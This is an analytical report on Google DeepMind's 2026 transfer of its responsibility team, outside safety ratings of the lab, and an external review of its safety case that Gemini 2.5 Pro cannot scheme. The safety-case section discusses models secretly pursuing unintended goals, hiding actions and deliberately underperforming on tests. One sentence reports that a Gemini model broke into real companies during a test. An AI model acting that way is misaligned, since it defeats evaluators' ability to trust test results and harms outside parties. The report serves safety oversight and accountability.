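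The chair of a listed company leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive, but GDM is a division of Google, and neither message mentioned a board for Hassabis to lead. His stated role in GDM's work is to advise. In September he voiced support for a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow AI development, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Two months earlier he could have given orders to the people building Gemini, but now he would have to persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai, who had just told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work".

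Hassabis wrote that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical. But neither he nor Pichai mentioned the responsibility team or said who would now be responsible for safety review.

Nolan reported that staff in London were shocked. Three engineers told her that losing Hassabis without getting a new chief executive meant that Google was partly absorbing the lab, and that power was moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called the change a small step in a continuing trend and said many people were upset about "losing some of the separation from Alphabet". Another said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Three days later, *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026), a newsletter, described engineers' fear that a longstanding firewall between DeepMind and Google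 was breaking down.

Google disputed this. A spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of GDM's leadership would stay in London, and that GDM would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

The word "firewall" overstates how separate DeepMind still was from Google by then. Google had rejected DeepMind's bid for independence in 2021, merged it with Google Brain in 2023 and put it in charge of the Gemini app in 2024. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while", so the August change may have had little effect on the daily running of Gemini. One engineer told Nolan that he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office, though Google said that Hassabis was present and frequently in the London office.

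The change mattered more to researchers with safety concerns because it left them fewer people to appeal to. The departure of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, became public minutes after Hassabis's news. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, had tried to enlist Dean against a Pentagon contract. Turner's months of internal advocacy failed and he resigned in June, but a junior researcher could have had few better advocates than Dean.

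### What the team does and what it feared

Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal first reported the transfer after seeing an internal email and discussions on a message board. Later accounts mostly repeat hers, so they don't confirm it independently. One of the fullest is *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* by Blueprint for Free Speech, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers.

The team's first job, testing for weapons risks, is essential to the Frontier Safety Framework because GDM can't tell whether a model has reached the Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons unless somebody measures how much help the model gives. The second job is monitoring the psychological effects of chatbots. None of the framework's five levels covers a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot or more distressed after talking to it. If the team stopped this work,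 the framework would not require GDM to replace it.

The team would keep its access to GDM's computing resources, according to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*. This matters because a serious test means running a large model thousands of times, and testers who have to ask the Gemini engineers for computing time will get less of it just before a launch, when everybody wants it. Daily News, an unsigned digest and the weakest of these sources, also reported that the safety teams for model behavior, privacy and security would stay in GDM. If so, Google was splitting up its safety staff and leaving the people who shape Gemini's behavior with its developers.

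According to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), the team's main worry was that the move would let its members see less of what the Gemini teams were building. They raised this with managers, and feared it would make it harder to ask the right research questions.

Even with unlimited computing power, testers can test the wrong thing if they don't know early what developers are planning. Suppose the Gemini developers plan to connect the next model to software for designing proteins. A biologist on the responsibility team who hears about this in the spring can spend the summer working out how someone might misuse the combination. If she hears about it only when the finished model arrives, she will probably run last year's questions on it, and it may pass. Similarly, if the app's designers decide to make Gemini warmer and give it a longer memory of past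 conversations, a researcher studying emotional dependence would want to recruit users before the change so that she could compare their behavior before and after. Researchers often learn of such plans more through lunch and shared meetings than through formal notices, and a reorganization can unintentionally cut off that informal contact.

DIGITIMES also raised a concern about spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. How much of that work the team did is unclear, since security staff were reportedly not part of the move. The timing was still poor, because Google had not yet told the public that a Gemini model had broken into three real companies during a test, which it had known since late July.

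Some members of the team were alarmed enough to ask for transfers to research groups that were staying in GDM. Google refused. The refusal was defensible, because losing the best-connected researchers in the first week would have badly damaged the 90-person team. But the people who asked to transfer knew the work well and thought they could no longer do it properly in global affairs. Refusing did not address that concern, and it gave them a reason to leave Google altogether.

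Google denied that the move would harm its safety programs. In a statement quoted by Blueprint for Free Speech, the company said that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". In that statement, Google did not explain how the team would stay in touch with the Gemini developers, which was the point the team's members had raised.

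### The Responsible Innovation team

Google had already moved one group of reviewers into global affairs. Jen Gennai set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to put the new AI Principles into practice, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. She had helped write the principles. Her team's specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice worked with product teams to check that products were fair, private and safe. The team evaluated Bard in March 2023, when Gennai reportedly removed her reviewers' recommendation against the launch.

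Google broke up the team in January 2024. *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* (Chen, 2024) reported that about 90 percent of its members went to trust and safety and the other 10 percent stayed in Responsible Innovation. Trust and safety was then part of global affairs, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Gennai and another influential member, Sara Tangdall, left the team the same month. Employees doubted that Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly, although Pichai had just put responsible AI first among the company's priorities for the year.

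Given this history, the phrase "closer together" in Google's 2026 statement would be literally true if trust and safety was still in global affairs. GDM's testers would then be joining most of the people who once checked Google's products against the AI Principles, or their successors.

The split of Responsible Innovation is a discouraging precedent. The team kept its name but had only a tenth of its staff and no founder. A product manager who wanted a review in February 2024 would have had to find out who now did them. The responsibility team moved as a whole group in 2026, but a later manager could similarly divide it among units that do similar work.

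Still, outsiders can infer little from a break-up about the quality of the reviews that followed. Pichai said in April 2024 that Google was investing more in AI testing in trust and safety, so some of the transferred reviewers may have ended up with more resources. Under Gennai, they had been a separate team with a good charter and had still lost their most important argument. Google might reasonably have concluded that testers in a large operational group would achieve more than a small team of advisers.

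The two teams also did different work. Responsible Innovation reviewed projects from all over Google, so it made sense to put it in a central organization. The responsibility team focuses mainly on the Gemini models and the people who talk to them, and GDM runs both the models and the app. It is less clear what the team gains from global affairs to make up for being further from GDM.

### The opposite reason in 2024

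In April 2024, Pichai had moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams the other way, into Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to the people building the models. He said this move and the transfers to trust and safety would make responsibility and accountability clearer. Google gave a similar reason for the 2026 transfer, but this time the aim was to bring the responsibility teams closer to each other.

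It is unclear whether the same people were involved. The Research teams went back at least to February 2021, when Google tried to stabilize its responsible AI groups by putting them under one executive, Marian Croak, during the dispute over Timnit Gebru's departure (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). Some of Croak's researchers could have joined the responsibility team after 2024 and others may have gone to groups that stayed in the lab, but GDM also had responsibility staff of its own. Anyone in all of these groups would have been reorganized in 2021, 2024 and 2026, and each time would have had to work out again which engineers would tell them things early.

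Google could defend both decisions. In April 2024 nobody had much experience of testing a model for weapons risks, GDM had not yet published its framework, and testers had to invent their methods alongside the engineers. By 2026 the framework was in its fourth version, and California and the European Union had rules about risk assessments for the most powerful models. Some of the testing had come to resemble compliance work, which companies usually keep separate from the department being checked, as banks do with risk management and trading.

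This is a good argument for the routine part of the work. A team can run a fixed set of chemistry questions on each new model from anywhere in the company, as long as it gets the right version in time. The argument is weaker for research into new dangers, where the team first has to notice what has changed. The members who asked to stay in GDM apparently saw their work as research, since they asked to join research groups.

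### Two kinds of pressure

The move did end one conflict of interest. While the team was in GDM, Kavukcuoglu was responsible for both the testers and the release of Gemini, and he could settle a disagreement between the testers and the people releasing the model without anyone above him hearing of it. With the testers in global affairs, a serious dispute would involve two organizations and might have to go to Pichai. An executive will probably take more care before ignoring a warning about biological weapons if he has to explain his reasons to the chief executive.

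But this works only if the head of global affairs is willing to have the argument, and Google's history is not encouraging. In the rush after ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, then president of global affairs, passed Pichai's demand for speed on to the reviewers, although he was not responsible for shipping a model himself.

Global affairs also has its own interests, which vary by subject. On weapons, they partly favor good testing. A false statement to regulators about severe risks could be expensive and very embarrassing for Google, so its lawyers would want to know about a dangerous result before an outsider found it.

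The move is more awkward for the studies of chatbot users. If the team found that Gemini made lonely teenagers lonelier, legislators drafting chatbot rules and lawyers suing Google would want that finding. Under the new arrangement, the researchers would work for the organization that lobbies those legislators. Without suppressing the study, a manager could ask for a larger sample or suggest that next year's budget go to something with clearer results. GDM's managers would not have welcomed the finding either, but they could have used it to fix the app.

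GDM had already combined some safety and policy work before the move. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, a speaker's biography, describes Lue as GDM's vice president of frontier AI global affairs, in charge of its legal, public policy and frontier safety and governance teams. Lue, previously DeepMind's general counsel, was therefore responsible both for presenting the lab's case to governments and for some of the rules on severe risks. It isn't clear whether any of the 90 worked for him. His post weakens the complaint that Google was mixing lobbying with safety for the first time, but he worked inside the lab, where his staff were colleagues of the people training the models.

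The larger problem is that Google moved the people who test models, when separation from the builders is more useful to the people who approve releases. The Launch Review forum, which approves releases, was still part of GDM in Google's most recent description of it. The testers may therefore know less about the next model, and the people deciding on its release are no more independent than they were.

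Google could fix some of this without moving anyone again. It could give the team a written right to see development plans and early versions of each model, and have it report its results directly to the forum. Helen King, who leads the team, might also hear about projects through the Responsibility and Safety Council if she still co-chairs it, but her successor at global affairs might not get that role.

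### What has come out since September

Little has emerged about how the transfer has worked in practice. The safety report for Argon appeared about six weeks after the planned date of the move and included a full chapter on weapons risks, so the testing evidently did not stop. But the team must have done much of that work while it was still in GDM, or before it had lost any of its contacts there. A model that developers begin planning in 2027 would be a better test of whether the team still hears about developments early.

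Members of the team could settle the question by speaking publicly, but doing so carried risks for some of GDM's staff. In October 2026 two researchers who had resigned, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, drew attention to a clause in GDM's British contracts that barred staff for life from criticizing Google. Kirsch posted the text from an agreement he had signed in 2024 and said it had no exemption for whistleblowing. IBTimes UK reported that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some found it in their own contracts. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. A few days later Google said it had removed the restriction on former employees from contracts for new hires, but existing contracts did not change.

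British law voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety. A tester who found that Google had hidden a dangerous result would probably have that protection. A tester who only thought the move had made her work worse might not, because a bad reorganization is not obviously a danger to anyone's health. But outsiders would need to hear complaints of the second kind to judge the move. The reviewers of DeepMind Health had signed no clause restricting what they could disclose, so they could speak freely.

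Liguori and Kirsch left over Google's military work, not the transfer. In April Google had signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, Kirsch told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were not "sufficient or meaningful enough" for such settings. He also said the company seemed to have little ability to monitor its systems after delivering them. Google said its agreements include conditions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

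If Kirsch is right about monitoring, the responsibility team's work matters more for these customers than for ordinary ones. Google can notice when someone misuses the Gemini app and close the account, but it may never find out about misuse on a classified network. The tests it runs before delivery therefore have to catch more of the problems.

In May, some of GDM's London staff sought influence outside Google's review process by starting a union drive, which Nolan reported was the first formal attempt to unionize a leading AI lab. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. Recognition would give the union a legal right to negotiate over pay and hours, but not to see a model's test results or delay a launch. Members hope it would also give them some leverage over how Google uses their work.

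## What outside assessors can see and how they judge it

People outside Google must judge its safety reviewers mostly from documents the company chooses to publish. Two nonprofits do this regularly and compare Google DeepMind with its competitors. Other assessors have looked at a single safety argument or at the models themselves.

### How the ratings work

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. They used company documents, benchmark results and press reports, and sent each company a survey. GDM was one of five companies that answered.

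Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A+ to F. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

An expert can therefore discount a policy that looks good only on paper. But readers can't easily trace a grade to its reasons, because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. A few indicators also measure agreement with the institute more than safety. Companies can gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

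SaferAI, which specializes in risk management, scores the safety frameworks that companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It quoted the passage behind each score, so anyone can check the reasoning, but it gave companies credit for what they had written, whether or not they followed it.

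The scores ran from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. A company that adopted its peers' best commitment on each criterion would still score only 51 percent, so the standard is very demanding. That company would score 75 percent on governance, where the median was 20. Governance is probably the easiest area to improve, since it needs no scientific breakthrough and companies in the industry have already written most of the rules.

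The two ratings are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and uses some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel does the grading.

### Third place with a C

The Future of Life Institute gave GDM a C overall in July 2026, with 2.01 points on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. GDM ranked third, as it had a year earlier, when the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave it a C- and 1.76 points. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reported that OpenAI had just overtaken it. The gain since then is weak evidence that GDM has become safer, because it is less than one step on the letter scale and the institute has added indicators on military work and major incidents.

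SaferAI lowered its rating of GDM's risk management to 20 percent in 2025. Semafor reported that Meta had overtaken GDM, which had scored twice as high as Meta in October 2024.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) published a breakdown of governance scores on SaferAI's criteria. The table lists those scores alongside the 2026 grades and who approves a release under each company's framework.

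| Company | Overall score, 2026 | Governance grade, 2026 | Governance score, 2025 | Who approves a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 48% | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 38% | Company leaders, whom a board committee can overrule |
| GDM | 2.01 | C- | 16% | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 15% | The chief AI officer |
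| xAI | 0.65 | F | 23% | Not defined |

GDM's 16 percent is a weighted average. GDM scored 90 percent for having a committee that advises management on risk, but this was one of six equally weighted criteria in a category worth a fifth of the total, so it added only about 3 points. GDM scored zero for an executive risk officer, internal audit and a board committee on risk.

xAI did better than GDM on these criteria in 2025, largely because it had described who was responsible for each risk and what to do in an incident. A year later the expert panel gave xAI an F for governance. The two scores measure different things a year apart, but the contrast suggests that a company can do fairly well on a scale for written promises without persuading anyone that it is well run.

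The 2026 panel also criticized the leading developers for weakening their promises to pause. One expert thought GDM had in effect voided the pause commitments it made in earlier versions of its framework. Axios wrote that the findings suggested the labs' voluntary safety system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

### Weak practice or missing disclosure

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. SaferAI's scale has the same problem, because a company scores 0 percent on a practice its framework doesn't mention, even if it follows that practice.

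Several of GDM's low marks seem to reflect poor disclosure. It scored 0 percent for a board committee on risk, but Alphabet has told shareholders that its full board and three board committees oversee AI. According to the 2026 grading sheet, GDM's framework identifies no decision-making body, although Google had said in February that the Launch Review forum approves model releases. The sheet also lists the Responsibility and Safety Council as two separate bodies, an easy mistake because Google describes the council so briefly.

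Similarly, GDM has no public whistleblowing policy, but it described its internal rules in the survey, and the institute's staff scored their quality at 5.6 out of 10. Anthropic's published policy got 5.7 and OpenAI's got 5.4.

Relying on a company's own account can also make the company look too good. The staff gave Google 9 out of 10 for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. But one of the former GDM researchers who objected to the lifetime ban on criticizing Google said his contract had no whistleblowing exemption. Google's policy may have overridden the ban, but an employee who had read only the contract would not have known that.

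GDM's low governance grade is therefore better evidence of secrecy than of bad practice. But the secrecy counts against Google. Naming the body that approves a safety case would take one sentence, and an earlier version of the framework did name councils. If Google had a body that could overrule the head of the division, it would have good reason to say so. The panel mainly recommended that GDM establish clear decision-making authority, because it was unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of executives.

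Naming the decision-maker doesn't make the decision independent, though. At Anthropic and Meta, the people named are executives of the company that wants to launch. At OpenAI, the named decision-makers can override the internal safety advisers, a power the panel wanted removed. It is useful for outsiders to know who is responsible, but a higher governance grade doesn't mean that these companies' reviewers can stop a launch.

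The evidence also predates the 2026 reorganization, so the grades describe an organization that has since changed.

### An outside review of a safety case

In 2025 GDM researchers published a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside Google. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument had two steps:

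1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can, and would also need at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, judging by its results on test tasks.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the safety case separately, to avoid influencing one another. Then they checked each step using Assurance 2.0, a method for testing safety arguments. They also worked out how a model might cause harm inside Google and built three counter-arguments. The paper's authors included Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop Assurance 2.0, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who also worked on the study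 of company frameworks.

They rejected the first step because people have caused enormous damage without hiding anything. In two such cases, one bad change got past ordinary controls. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

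CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. The reviewers wrote their own definition of severe harm because GDM had not included one in the safety case. Both incidents were also accidents, while the safety case was about a model acting deliberately. But a scheming model might be able to pass off a harmful change as an honest mistake, and it would then need less skill at hiding its actions than GDM assumed.

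On the second step, the reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities on GDM's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. The model might have tools or information in real use that it did not have in the tests, or it might have done badly on the tests on purpose. The reviewers wanted proof that it had not done so, which is probably more than any developer can supply now. They accepted that the gaps reflected the state of the field rather than a problem specific to GDM.

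They also criticized the safety case for not specifying when it would stop being valid. The case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, but GDM's engineers are working to improve some of them, because awareness of its situation makes a model more useful as well as more dangerous.

Some of the most important questions were impossible to answer from outside:

- whether GDM had used the safety case in a decision to deploy the model, or had written it only as research;
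- which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model, for what work, and under whose oversight;
- whether the argument covered the language model alone or also its tools and long-term memory;
- whether GDM had carried out a full analysis of the hazards, and why it considered the remaining doubts acceptable.

The framework did not require a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro's release, so GDM may have written this one as an exercise. If so, the reviewers judged it too strictly, because they chose their standard for arguments that support a deployment decision. That standard is right for a later model whose release depends on such an argument.

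Mary Phuong of GDM clarified the main claim before the review began, and GDM had a chance to comment on a draft, though the reviewers do not report a reply in the main text. They praised GDM for publishing an unusually explicit argument and releasing its tests, and worried that criticism might discourage other developers from doing the same. They suggested that developers show confidential evidence to trusted reviewers under controlled access. That would answer some of the questions above, but the reviewers would need to start early, because their single round took three months and Argon's restricted stage lasted 13 days.

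### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI can examine GDM's models directly and has worked with GDM on testing them since November 2023. On 11 December 2025, GDM announced a memorandum of understanding that extended the partnership from testing to research. GDM would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two organizations would publish joint reports (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*).

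They planned to study how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how AI might affect the economy, and how a model can harm a user's wellbeing even when it follows instructions correctly. The last topic overlaps with the responsibility team's work on chatbot users. Because that team is leaving GDM, a government partner with access to the models could be a useful second source on the topic.

But Isaac and Larter did not say what the institute could publish without Google's agreement. A joint report normally needs the consent of both sides, so it is a poor way to release a finding that one of them dislikes. Isaac and Larter also did not promise that the institute would get every new model before launch, or say how long it would have access. The reviewers of DeepMind Health had a clearer arrangement, because they could publish whatever they found.

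UK AISI has an advantage over those reviewers and the private testers GDM pays because Google doesn't choose the institute's staff or fund it. But Google controls the institute's access, and the institute can't learn from testing a model who at GDM read the results or whether they could have stopped the release.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 Google signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Future of Life Institute's panel had recommended similar measures for GDM two months earlier. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It is unclear whether Google has taken any steps to carry it out.

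Google could say that it already meets the accord's committee provision, since Alphabet has assigned AI oversight to existing committees. Hiring an outside auditor would be a bigger change. According to the Future of Life Institute, GDM's framework describes no internal or external audit. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which gives Google a stronger reason to prepare for an audit than the accord does.

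An auditor with access to internal records could answer questions that the other assessors could not, such as who approved Argon and what they had read. But auditors need a rule to check a company against. An auditor could confirm that somebody at GDM had signed a safety case, but not that the person had the authority under the framework to sign it.
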